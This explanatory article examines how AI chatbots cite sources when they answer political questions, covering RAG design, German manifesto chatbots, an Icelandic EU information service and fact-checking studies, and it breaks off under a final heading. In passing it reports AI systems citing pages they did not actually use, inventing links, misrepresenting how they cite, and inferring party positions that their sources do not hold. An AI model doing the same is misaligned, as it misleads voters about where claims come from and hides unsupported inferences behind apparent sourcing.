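# Tracing the sources behind AI-generated political answers with retrieval-augmented generation

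## What a citation in an AI answer has to establish

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a question-answering system searches for documents, and a language model then writes an answer with those documents in its input. Chatbots that search the web work this way, and they usually attach citations, which are markers or links that tie a claim (one checkable statement in the answer) to a web page or passage. An answer has traceability when its citations let a reader follow each claim back to its source and to whoever is responsible for that source.

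Voters have begun to rely on AI answers that cite sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a self-described liberal Democrat named Taylor, who asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options in the Los Angeles primary. Claude linked to voter guides, went through each race in detail and advised voting for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Taylor could check some of that answer by opening the links, but how much, and what the links would prove, depends on how the system produced the text.

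### Why a model's memory has no source

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and each wrong prediction slightly changes billions of numerical weights. These weights are the model's parametric memory, which holds whatever it can write about parties and elections without looking anything up. No part of this memory corresponds to a document. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, points out that the weights do not link back to the training data by default, and that the major developers keep the origins of that data secret. Asking the model for its source doesn't help, because the reply comes from the same weights. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links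 and invented titles and authors.

Researchers have tried to trace answers back to the training text behind them. The most direct attempt, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), searches all of a model's training data, some 3.2 billion documents, for word-for-word matches with its output, and takes about four and a half seconds per answer. This is possible because the training data for the team's model, OLMo, is public. The team warns users not to read the matches as causes of the output or as citations for it. A stock phrase can appear verbatim on ten pages while the model picked up the fact from another page that worded it differently.

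Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, estimated how much each training text pushed a model with 8 billion parameters towards a given factual answer. Their method was better than plain keyword search at finding texts that influenced the model, but keyword search was better at finding texts that state the fact. These two sets of texts often differed, though less so as models grew. Many influential texts only reinforced which names are common or what kind of answer such a question usually gets.

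Tracing an AI answer to its source is hard even under favourable conditions. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine small open models on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles, questioned them, and then tried to find the article behind each answer. Their best method placed a true source among its top ten candidates 52.2% of the time, averaged over plain questions and deliberately disguised ones, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary text search. The researchers also had the complete list of candidate articles, which someone tracing a commercial chatbot's answer about a political party does not have.

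*DebugLM* (2026) proposes a different approach, building source labels into training, because the explicit link to the data disappears once training compresses the data into weights. These labels may help developers one day, but they don't help a voter reading an answer from a model trained without them.

### How retrieval supplies a page to point to

RAG avoids the problem by searching before the model writes. Suppose an operator wants a chatbot that answers questions about party manifestos, one of them from the Harbour Party, which does not exist. Software first cuts each manifesto into passages. In OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the company's guide for developers, the default is 800 tokens per passage, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours, so that a sentence at the edge of one passage sits well inside the next. An embedding model then turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers,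 in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The user's question goes through the same process. The software compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *d*, commonly by cosine similarity:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The score is higher when the two vectors are closer in direction. The system sends the model the question and the best-scoring passages, at most ten by default in OpenAI's service, and the model writes its answer.

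Searching by meaning finds passages that a keyword search would miss. OpenAI's example is the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% on similarity of meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on shared words but only 28% on meaning. But a high score shows only that a passage is about the right subject. A rival party's attack on the Harbour Party's rent policy would probably also score high for a question about that policy.

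The name and the original design come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a generator, whose weights they called the parametric memory, to a searchable index of Wikipedia in 21 million passages of 100 words each. In the simpler of their two versions, the system weighs each retrieved passage by its relevance and adds up the results:

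p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

where the sum runs over the top few passages. One of their experiments is close to political use. They listed 82 offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each, first with a 2016 index and then with a 2018 one. With the index that matched the year, 70% and 68% of answers were right. With the wrong index, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. So the documents really did steer the answers, and an operator could update the system by replacing the index without retraining anything.

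The same paper presents evidence that the model's weights still contribute to answers even with retrieval. On one set of questions, the system still answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. When asked to write about Hemingway, it relied on a particular passage for the first token of a book title but hardly at all for the rest, and the generator alone could complete "The Sun" as "The Sun Also Rises". A claim can therefore actually come from a passage, the model's memory, or a mixture of both within a single sentence.

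Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that standard RAG retrieves passages but has no built-in way of referring to them as sources, so developers have to add one. A chatbot that can search the web also doesn't always search. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test with more than 600 prompts about the US midterms, in which two Claude models ran a web search 92% and 95% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models had no freshly retrieved page to cite, and many of the events came after their training data ends.

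*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines what a passage must do to justify a claim, which retrieval had left open. Under its standard, called Attributable to Identified Sources, the system must provide an identified text P along with its sentence s, and an ordinary reader must be willing to affirm "According to P, s". Simple inference is allowed, so a paragraph with George Harrison's birth date and the release date of *Wonderwall Music* is enough to support the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. The sentence must also make sense on its own, so annotators first read it without P and have to know, for instance, who "he" is. They then check it strictly against P, and missing context or a slightly altered detail makes it not fully attributable. The definition also takes time into account, which is useful for politics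 because "the party would cap rents" may be true of one election but not the next.

### One sentence and five questions

Take an answer from the manifesto chatbot:

> The Harbour Party would cap rent increases at 3% a year [1].

Anyone who wants to rely on a citation needs to know whether the link opens the original page, whether the page supports the claim, whether the model used the page, who is behind the page, and whether anyone checks.

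The link may lead to a page that no longer exists, to the party's front page, or to the manifesto from the previous election. The pledge might be real in all these cases, but the reader couldn't confirm it by following the link.

Suppose the link now opens the current manifesto, where page 41 contains the line "We will cap rent increases at 3% a year in social housing." The answer fails the test of Rashkin and colleagues because it omits the restriction to social housing. A reader could easily miss this, because a search for "3%" will find the figure and the reader may well stop there.

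Even if the manifesto supports the claim word for word, the model may have written the sentence from memory, having absorbed the pledge from news coverage during training, and then found a matching passage to cite. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact, and the text is identical whether or not the model used the document. They call a citation faithful only if the page both supports the claim and causally influenced it. The influence matters partly because manifestos change. If the party raises its cap from 3% to 5% and the operator loads the new edition, a model working from the passage will write 5%, while one working from memory may still write 3% and cite the new manifesto. It also matters because much political writing is summary. Checking whether a page supports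 "the party is wary of regulating landlords" takes more judgement than checking whether it supports "3%", so a model's prior impression can be mistaken for a reading of the text.

The marker could also open a page called Renters' Voter Guide instead of the manifesto. The link works, the page supports the claim word for word, and the model took the sentence from it. But the guide belongs to a landlords' association that is campaigning against the Harbour Party, and the reader can't learn this from the answer. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude source quality from their standard and expect it to be assessed with other methods.

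A citation is checked only if a reader, journalist, researcher or member of the operator's staff opens the source. If nobody does, a wrong citation looks as convincing as a right one.

Passing a later test doesn't imply passing the earlier ones. A model can draw on page 41 but drop the words "in social housing", so that the page it used doesn't support what it wrote. A link can stop working the day after the model read the page. A good result on one test is weak evidence about the others, so when a company advertises "answers with sources", it is worth asking which tests the company has run.

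### Which source settles which kind of question

The five questions don't cover whether the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging truth, and "According to P" would hold even if P were a page full of errors. The answer's accuracy therefore depends on which source is chosen as P, and the right source depends on the kind of claim the answer makes.

The rent sentence is about a party's position, so the proper source is the manifesto, where the party states what it proposes. Mahn and Abbas's *VotingAid* describes a tool built on this principle, which retrieves sections of German party manifestos that bear on a user's stated opinion, compares the parties, and links each result to the relevant section. Mahn and Abbas acknowledge that a manifesto may not reflect what a party actually does. It may also omit some of the party's positions. The developers of a similar tool,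 Wahlweise, started from the questions in the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting quiz run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. According to heise online's *Electorally*, they could not always find concrete answers in the manifestos, because the quiz takes its answers directly from the parties. A claim that a party voted to cap rents needs a different citation from a claim that it would cap them. TUM's *wahl.chat* describes another German service that checks conduct separately, comparing the programmes with votes in the Bundestag and using news sources to assess whether a promise is realistic.

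For voting procedure (deadlines, polling places, registration), the authority is the body that runs the election. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how chatbots answer American voters, treats the websites of state election officials as the authoritative source. For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles this information with state and local officials. ChatGPT included the data in its answers with links to official sites, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Google combined it with official data from state and local governments, according to Richardson's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. Anthropic showed a banner pointing to the nonprofit's TurboVote service. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* reports that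 this banner came in addition to the generated answer, so the link doesn't show that TurboVote was the answer's source. For results, the right source also changes over time. ChatGPT took live counts from the Associated Press once polls had closed, while OpenAI named election officials as the authority on certified results.

An answer that repeats news about a candidate should cite the original reporting. If it claims that the Harbour Party's leader owns eleven rental flats, it should cite the newsroom that examined the land register, or the register itself. Copies and summaries may not include a later correction, and ten sites that repeat one report count as only one source.

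With contested facts, such as "rent caps reduce the building of new homes", a citation can open properly, support the claim and reflect what the model really used, and the answer can still mislead because it omits another study that found the opposite. The answer should cite primary data, such as building permits before and after a cap, or present the competing accounts side by side. The "according to" test is useful for writing these answers as well as for grading them. The landlords' association's page can establish that "according to the landlords' association, rent caps reduce building", but not the same claim without the attribution. An answer that drops the attribution presents the position of one party to a dispute as established fact.

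Real answers mix these kinds of claims, often under a single citation. "The Harbour Party would cap rent increases at 3%, which would choke off construction" might carry one link to the manifesto, which can establish only the proposed cap, not its effect on construction. The advice Taylor got in Los Angeles was even more mixed. Voter guides can support a description of Bass or of Nithya Raman, the council member who was the other option, and polls can support an estimate of Pratt's chances. But unless one of the guides gave the same tactical advice, Claude inferred for itself that Taylor should vote for Bass, and there was no source to cite for that inference.

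## Choosing the documents a political answer may draw on

An operator can restrict the system to a curated corpus, which is a fixed set of documents the operator has chosen and vetted, or allow open web search, which retrieves pages from the live internet with no fixed list of permitted sources. If the corpus contains only the party manifestos, the system cannot retrieve the landlords' association's guide when it answers a question about the Harbour Party. With open web search, it could. The operator of a curated corpus knows every page a citation could point to, but the system has no source for a question those pages don't cover. Open web search finds something on almost every question, but nobody has vetted the pages in advance.

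### Chatbots built on party manifestos

Wahlweise, from the Thuringian company AIUI, appeared before the 2024 state elections in eastern Germany. Its makers divided the party programmes into short thematic excerpts, and Meta's Llama 3 model rewrites the excerpts that match a user's question. According to heise online, they also replaced the party names with aliases so that any bias from the model's training would not affect how it described a party. Five students built wahl.chat for the federal election of February 2025. According to TUM, it uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer from election programmes and other party documents, and the search service Perplexity to add information from news sites and other web pages.

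Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, tested both shortly before that election. They asked the chatbots where each of five parties stood on the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, the official voting quiz. The parties themselves answer each statement with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". One wording of the question offered all three options, and the other asked only whether the party agreed or not. wahl.chat's answer differed from the party's own in 25% of cases, and Wahlweise's in 54%.

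Most of wahl.chat's deviations were mild. It gave the opposite of the party's answer in 5.53% of cases, and in the other deviations either the chatbot or the party was neutral while the other took a side. In one reversal, the FDP, a liberal party, had agreed that new heating systems should be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. The documents were about heating but didn't settle the question, so wahl.chat reported the FDP's support for climate-friendly heating, openness to different technologies and carbon trading, and guessed from these that the party "could be opposed".

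Wahlweise's answers depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question. In 99 of the 190 party-statement pairs (five parties, 38 statements), it reported agreement or neutrality under the three-option wording but disagreement under the yes-or-no wording. The conservative CDU, for example, was neutral on restricting strikes in critical infrastructure. Wahlweise reported that the party agreed under the three-option wording, because it favours modern working-time models, but treated the manifesto's silence as disagreement under the yes-or-no wording, because nothing indicated that the party wanted a restriction.

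A model can still go beyond a curated corpus. In a question about education policy, researchers also asked Wahlweise which party shared the values of a banned far-right group. It named the FDP, an answer very unlikely to have come from a manifesto.

### Why the Wahl-O-Mat is an imperfect yardstick

The 25% and 54% count more than errors, because the manifestos do not always answer the quiz's questions, as Wahlweise's makers had found. Suppose the Harbour Party says in the quiz that it would abolish the tax on second homes, but never mentions the tax in its manifesto. A chatbot limited to the manifesto should then reply that it has found no position. Dormuth and colleagues would count that reply as a deviation, because for Wahlweise they classed "no clear position", a stated lack of context and a refusal to answer as neutral. Wahlweise's filter for sensitive terms also blocked the statement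 on abortion for every party, which added "neutral" answers unrelated to the documents.

wahl.chat provided a real example of the problem. Asked whether the Greens wanted to abolish the EU's higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, it inferred that they were probably against the idea. Two days later, given the same prompt, it replied that the materials contained no explicit position and that it could derive neither agreement nor opposition. Someone tracing the answer to its source would prefer the later reply, whatever the Greens told the quiz.

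Other deviations are plain failures. The Social Democrats' programme explicitly mentioned continued military support for Ukraine, and the party had agreed with it in the quiz, yet Wahlweise reported no clear position under one wording and disagreement under the other. Either the search missed the passage or the model didn't use it. Dormuth and colleagues don't count how many deviations were of this kind. A press release from TU Dortmund (2025) said the chatbots' answers sometimes departed strongly from the party programmes, but the rates it gave compare the answers with the Wahl-O-Mat, so the share that contradicted the programmes themselves remains unknown. The rates also describe only early 2025, and in spot checks a few days later the team could no longer reproduce all of them, particularly for wahl.chat.

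A model can answer wrongly because it misreads its sources or because they lack the right text, and an earlier experiment helps to separate the two. *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (Chalkidis, 2024) tested how well Mixtral, an open model, could predict European parties' answers to a similar quiz. Mixtral was right 82% of the time from memory and 91% when it also received an excerpt that experts had picked for the question, so it could use the right text when given it. But for the Europe-wide parties, automatic retrieval from their manifestos beat web retrieval by only 1.5%. Chalkidis read the retrieved paragraphs and found that they were not always closely relevant. The experts could also take excerpts from public media statements, which a manifesto corpus leaves out.

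A chatbot's answers could also be compared with independent judgements of the parties' positions. Party Check, a voting aid for the March 2026 election in Rhineland-Palatinate, uses political scientists' expertise to place the parties instead of the parties' own answers, according to Rhine-Main Universities' *RMU scientists develop Wahl-O-Mat alternative*. This guards against parties that describe themselves flatteringly, but someone would still have to read the manifesto to check whether a chatbot had reported its documents correctly.

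### The Icelandic test of both choices

The most direct comparison of a curated corpus with open web search involves Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but editorially independent service at the University of Iceland that answers the public's questions about the European Union. It had been largely dormant since 2013, and its staff were reviving it for Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks on joining the EU. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of an AI answering system before the relaunch.

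The curated version searched the service's own archive of about 670 relevant articles, which experts had written and editors had approved between 2011 and 2013. The web version ran its own searches, with instructions to prefer a list of trusted domains and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Both used Google's Gemini models. Because the service had no users yet, the researchers had a model write 287 questions from material that a fact-checking project had collected on the referendum debate. They covered policy arguments, each camp's positions, history, common misconceptions, comparisons with countries such as Norway, and the referendum itself.

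Each version answered all 287 questions. Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, produced 551 evaluations of 449 of the answers. They judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it answered the question and whether it was accurate. They could also flag any cited source they considered unfit.

#### What the flags measure

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they examined (65 of 187) and in 6% of the archive answers (16 of 262). These rates aren't directly comparable because reviewers applied different criteria to each group. They could flag web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and archive articles only as outdated, because editors had already vetted the archive. Reviewers therefore couldn't flag an archive article for being one-sided or irrelevant. The study assumes that the archive is trustworthy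 and doesn't test it.

Reviewers flagged web sources 110 times, 87 for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. In written comments, they most often objected that a page came from a partisan or otherwise non-objective outlet (17 comments), that it was an opinion piece (16), or that the answer cited a secondary report although the original was available (15). The 35% figure depends partly on how many sources an answer cites. Web answers cited 5.8 on average, and the flags fell on roughly 10% of all citations, so most of the sources in a typical answer were not flagged. Nearly every flag reflects a single reviewer's judgement, since two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers.

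Whether a source is suitable depends on what the answer uses it for. One reviewer had flagged a source where an answer used it for facts, but commented that the same source was entirely appropriate in an answer about what people were saying in the debate.

A reader who judges a web answer by its fluency and relevance would miss the problem of a flagged source. Web answers with a flagged source did about as well as the others on answering the question, staying in scope, reading well and avoiding invented content. But reviewers judged fewer of them publishable with minor edits (47% against 81%), so an editor can catch part of the problem from an overall impression.

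#### What happens to unanswered questions

The archive's weakness was coverage. Its answers addressed the question in 48.5% of evaluations, compared with 91.5% for web answers. Reviewers saw both answers to 179 of the questions. Among these, 82 were addressed only by the web answer and 8 only by the archive answer. As expected from a collection that stops in 2013, the archive version left most questions about the camps' current positions unanswered.

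An unanswered question also lowers the other scores, because a reply that declines to answer is hard to rate as well scoped or ready to publish. Einarsson and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only evaluations of answers that addressed the question, 204 for the web and 159 for the archive.

| Criterion | Web, all | Archive, all | Web, answered only | Archive, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
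| Factually accurate | 80.7% | 71.0% | 85% | 89% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 78.9% | 85.4% | 81% | 92% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 67.3% | 52.4% | 72% | 87% |

The web's lead in accuracy disappears (the remaining difference is not statistically significant), and the archive moves well ahead on readiness to publish. The archive's sources are also relevant more often, at 78% against 65%. This is encouraging for curated corpora, but the two versions are no longer judged on the same questions. The archive is now judged only on subjects it covers, while the web is still judged on nearly all the questions. The recalculation shows that the archive version writes good answers when it has the material, but it can't show that the archive would do better on the excluded questions.

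#### When declining is the right answer

The archive version was instructed to state when the articles did not contain enough information, and 87% of the evaluations in which it failed to answer contained such a statement. The scoring counts this as failure, but declining can spare the voter an answer with a misleading citation. Suppose a voter asks what the government has promised fishermen in the 2026 campaign, and the newest article dates from 2013. Any answer would have to come from the model's memory or from a passage about an earlier government, and a citation to the archive would make it look checked.

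That justifies the individual reply, but not a service that leaves half its questions unanswered. Voters who get no answer will probably ask a general chatbot instead. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that the operator should widen and update the archive rather than let the model rely on it less. Anyone evaluating such a service should count supported answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. They should also check whether the refusals were justified, since Wahlweise reported no clear position on Ukraine when the manifesto had one.

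### How far instructions can steer a web search

An operator who needs the web's coverage might try to match the archive's reliability by telling the model which sites to trust. Einarsson and colleagues tested this by running the 287 questions through the web version twice more, once with a list of trusted domains in the instructions and once without it. The list included EU institutions, Icelandic ministries, statistical offices and selected news outlets. Including it raised the share of citations that went to listed domains from 12% to 21%, so most citations still went to other sites.

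A citation outside the list isn't necessarily bad, and the reviewers did not assess the sources in this experiment. The list was also open to dispute. It came from the same fact-checking project that had supplied the material for the questions, and it included the Irish branch of the European Movement, a pro-EU association, among reputable news outlets. It omitted RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, so a system that cited only listed sources could not draw on RÚV's reporting.

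The study's oddest result also involves RÚV. The system never cited it in the 287 web answers prepared for the reviewers, but in the experiment it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The outlets in the original answers had audiences that were to the right of the Icelandic population, and Útvarp Saga, a station that reviewers often flagged, appeared frequently. In the experiment, the political lean disappeared and Útvarp Saga rarely appeared.

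The model, questions and search tool were the same, and the instructions were nearly identical. But in the experiment the model had to return its citations as a structured list, whereas originally it had written them at the end of its text, and the runs took place a few days apart. The study can't separate the effects of these two differences. Either way, an operator can't assume that a source check on one set-up still holds after a seemingly technical change. A researcher who tests a model through a developer interface may also see different sources from those the public sees.

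Icelandic makes the problem worse. Only about 370,000 people speak it, and there was little authoritative material on many of the referendum questions. Weak sources fill the search results in such a gap, called a data void, and partisan or state-run sites can exploit it. An instruction to prefer good sources doesn't help if the search returns none.

### What the PolitiFact study gave its models

The evidence for curation that looks strongest comes from fact-checking. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on its six-step scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Their score was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the six ratings equally.

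In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models fact-checking from memory scored between 0.14 and 0.38. The team then built a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the models the summaries that best matched each claim. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.90, and the average improvement across models and settings was 233%. The study attributes the gain to access to "high-quality, curated evidence".

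But each summary ended with a note giving PolitiFact's verdict on the claim, and the database included articles about the same claims used in the test. When the model received six summaries per claim, the matching one was among them 98% of the time. In nearly every case, then, the model could copy the correct verdict from its input. DeVerna and colleagues did not run a version without the verdicts, so we can't tell from their study alone how much the models gained from the evidence and how much from the verdicts.

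The results for web search also show that much of the curated database's advantage came from supplying a published ruling that a good web search could often find. GPT-4o with web search scored 0.76 without the database and 0.92 with it, an improvement of only 21%. In 46% of its answers, it had linked directly to PolitiFact's article on the claim.

Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, come closest to the missing test. They took 2,982 claims with their PolitiFact articles and had annotators delete by hand every sentence that revealed the verdict, along with the fact-checkers' commentary linking the facts. This removed about 18% of the text but kept the facts. Three small open models then rated the claims on a five-step scale, once with the full articles and once with the stripped ones. Macro F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.20 for Gemma 2, from 0.48 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1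 and from 0.37 to 0.26 for Mistral. Random guessing among five equally common labels would score about 0.20, so two of the three models did about as well as guessing when they had only the facts.

These figures don't transfer directly to GPT-4o, and even less to the models of late 2026. The score of a larger Llama model that worked through each claim as a series of smaller questions fell only from 0.45 to 0.38. The annotators also removed analysis that readers need, such as sentences explaining that a true statistic omits important context, because these count as conclusions. Even so, the conclusions probably account for a large part of the 233%, and perhaps most of it for weaker models. None of these studies tests strong models on the same database with its rulings removed, which would settle the question.

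Hindsight can inflate such scores even when the documents include no fact-checks, because they may include pages published after the claim. A chatbot checking a claim from last night's debate has no such pages to draw on. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) removed fact-checking sites from the evidence in a standard set of claims. A model correctly judged 78.2% of the claims as true or false when it had only pages they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% when later pages were included. They attribute about half of that gain to strict hindsight and the rest to the thinner evidence left after removing late and undated pages. In a second collection, where few pages postdated the claim, the effect was negligible.

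An archive of fact-checks can still serve voters well. If PolitiFact has already examined a claim, the system can report the verdict, attribute it to PolitiFact and link to the article. But looking up a ruling successfully is little evidence of how the system would judge a new claim. DeVerna and colleagues' models also rarely detected that the matching summary was missing, and often gave a rating anyway, although "not enough information" was one of the options. The Icelandic archive version was much better at declining, so a curated corpus doesn't by itself produce a system that declines when it should.

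### Matching the choice to the answer

A curated corpus is the better choice for a party's stated position, but a corpus of manifestos alone is too narrow. An operator could add the parties' official replies to the Wahl-O-Mat quiz, with the short justifications that parties may supply, and date and label each document. The system could then cite these replies where the manifesto does not address an issue. The German chatbots inferred positions from general language about technology or working hours, and the system should not do this.

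Parliamentary votes also suit a curated corpus, because the official record is finite and has a clear owner. FragDenStaat's *Real-O-Mat* compares users' views with how German parties voted in the last legislative term.

The case for curation is even stronger for deadlines, polling places and identification rules, because a few official pages contain the answer and a mistake can make someone lose their vote. However, a page that was correct at the last election may now be wrong. If the current page is missing, the system should decline to answer and refer the voter to the election office.

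Answers about candidates need to draw on the open web, because a fixed collection won't include the latest news, such as a resignation that morning. An operator who wants to exclude certain sites should block them in the search software, since the model may still use them if its instructions only state a preference. Even a strict filter works on whole sites, so it can't remove individual untrustworthy pages from a site it allows. Reviewers in Iceland flagged several pages on Vísir, a mainstream news portal, as untrustworthy, all of them opinion pieces by outside contributors.

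Contested questions, such as how EU membership would affect fishing, call for both an archive and the open web. The archive can supply vetted background, and the web can add this year's arguments and figures. Einarsson and colleagues deliberately left Evrópuvefur's own articles off the web version's list of trusted sources, and reviewers noticed several times that one of those articles would have been better than the page the system cited. Adding the archive to the web version would therefore be an easy improvement. The answer should still mark which statements come from vetted articles and which from the open web, because otherwise unreviewed pages gain credibility from the archive.

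Someone must still decide which sites a combined system may use. If a public body keeps that list during a referendum, it gains influence over which arguments voters see, and the losing side will have reason to ask who drew it up. Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting users restrict the domains themselves before they ask a question, though few mainstream chatbots offer this. At a minimum, the operator can publish the list and the reasons for it, so that outsiders can challenge the omission of a source like RÚV.

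## How citations get attached to the generated text

After the operator chooses the documents, the system must connect individual sentences of an answer to them. Systems do this in several ways, but the number or link that readers see looks much the same in each. The designs differ mainly in when the system picks the source, and this timing limits what a reader can learn from a citation about where a sentence came from.

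### Writing first and searching afterwards

One design adds sources to a finished answer. The model answers from memory, and software then splits the answer into claims, searches for each one and attaches a page that seems to support it. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes RARR, a system that does this for the output of any text generator. RARR also edits claims that the search results don't support and keeps as much of the original text as it can.

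This design needs no access to the model, so a newsroom could apply it to an answer copied from someone else's chatbot. It can also catch errors. If an answer gives the Harbour Party's proposed cap on rent increases as 3%, but the party has since raised it to 5%, the search may find the new manifesto and the software can correct the figure.

A link found by a search after the model writes its answer can't show where a claim came from, because the page was not in the model's input when it wrote the claim. The model may have learned from the same page during training, but the search can't establish that.

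Google's chatbot Gemini used to have a button that searched the web for content similar to each statement and highlighted the matches in green. In a help page from 2024, Google warned that the link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". Google's current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, covers all the source links in Gemini's answers and says only that they may include content related to parts of the response. Another page, *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it cites sources when a user asks about it.

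### Matching sentences to retrieved passages

A RAG system can also add its citations late. Once the model has written its answer, software compares each sentence *s* with each retrieved passage *p*. In the simplest version, it cites the passage with the highest score:

citation(*s*) = the retrieved passage *p* that maximises score(*s*, *p*)

The score may count shared words or come from an entailment check, in which a second model judges whether the passage implies the sentence. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in each. Counting words takes little compute, but it is hard to decide how much overlap is enough. Entailment models are more accurate but struggle when a sentence needs several passages to support it. Political comparisons often need more than one passage. For example, "The Harbour Party's rent cap is stricter than the Tide Party's" may follow only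 from the two parties' manifestos together.

A language model can do the matching too. In Claude's Research feature, a lead agent plans the work and several others search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a separate "CitationAgent" that then goes through the documents and the research report to find where citations belong.

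These citations are slightly stronger evidence of a sentence's source than citations found by searching after the answer is written, because the model had the cited passage in its input. But the formula above uses only the sentence and the passages, so the software assigns the same citation whether the model took the 3% cap from the manifesto or from its training data. A better matching method would find passages that support the sentence better, but it still couldn't show what the model relied on.

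CityLAB Berlin's AI assistant for public administration, BärGPT, shows a list of the retrieved passages with each answer instead of footnotes within the text. *BärGPT Devlog #2* reports that footnotes weren't consistent or good enough in tests, possibly because the open model behind the assistant is fairly small. Software can compile the list without the model, so it is a reliable record of what the search supplied. The reader still has to work out which passage, if any, supports each sentence.

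### Letting the model write the markers

In many systems, the model writes the citations itself as it goes. The developer numbers the passages and asks for the numbers in the answer. For the manifesto chatbot, the prompt might look like this:

```
Answer the question using only the numbered passages.
After each sentence, cite the passages that support it, e.g. [1].
If the passages do not answer the question, reply that you
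found no position.
```

[1] Harbour Party manifesto, page 40:
    "Rents have risen faster than wages for ten years."
[2] Harbour Party manifesto, page 41:
    "We will cap rent increases at 3% a year in social housing."
[3] Tide Party manifesto, page 12:
    "We reject rent caps of any kind."

Question: What would the Harbour Party do about rents?
```

Before sending this prompt, the software saves a table that links the number 2 to the manifesto's web address and to page 41. The prompt doesn't need to include the address. The model generates the sentence "The Harbour Party would cap rent increases in social housing at 3% a year" and then the marker "[2]", predicting both token by token. The software then scans the text for numbers in brackets, looks up 2 in its table and replaces the marker with a link to page 41.

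A citation's number may change before the reader sees it. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, numbers displayed citations from 1 upwards and reuses a number when the same source is cited again. The "[1]" a reader sees may therefore not be the first passage the model received.

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, uses the same principle with a different notation. The model writes a short source name such as "block5" between unusual characters that closely match those it was trained on, and the developer's software turns the name into a link. The conversion can fail, and in August 2026 developers on OpenAI's community forum were discussing citation markers that had appeared in the text of answers.

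#### Errors the lookup can and can't catch

If the model writes "[7]" after receiving three passages, the lookup fails and the software can delete the marker. If it writes "[1]" instead of "[2]", the lookup succeeds, but the reader is sent to page 40 and finds a complaint about rising rents instead of a pledge. Only a separate check of the page's content would reveal that mistake.

Even the first kind of error goes undetected unless the developer checks for it. OpenAI's sample code for reading markers checks that a source name has the right form, but not that it appears in the list of retrieved sources. OpenAI leaves that validation to the developer and suggests telling the model never to invent source names, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The risk is greater when the model writes full web addresses, because it can invent one that no search returned.

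#### What the instructions do to the markers

The developer also decides how much text each citation marker points to. OpenAI recommends blocks, such as a single paragraph, because citing whole documents is imprecise and citing line ranges is harder for the model. Among the studies that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 43% cited whole documents, 40% paragraphs and 12% single sentences. A link to a 120-page manifesto may be correct, but the reader still has to search the document for the supporting passage.

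Other instructions make a citation marker harder to interpret. The prompt that Qian and colleagues use for their first drafts requires at least one citation in every sentence, so a model following it can't leave an unsourced sentence uncited. One of OpenAI's sample prompts places citations at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long, so the reader can't tell whether a link covers the last sentence or the whole paragraph. OpenAI also offers an optional instruction to cite a reliable source for each major viewpoint on debated topics. This is sensible for political balance, but it could lead a model to cite a page that contributed nothing to its answer.

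#### Why a marker may or may not reflect use

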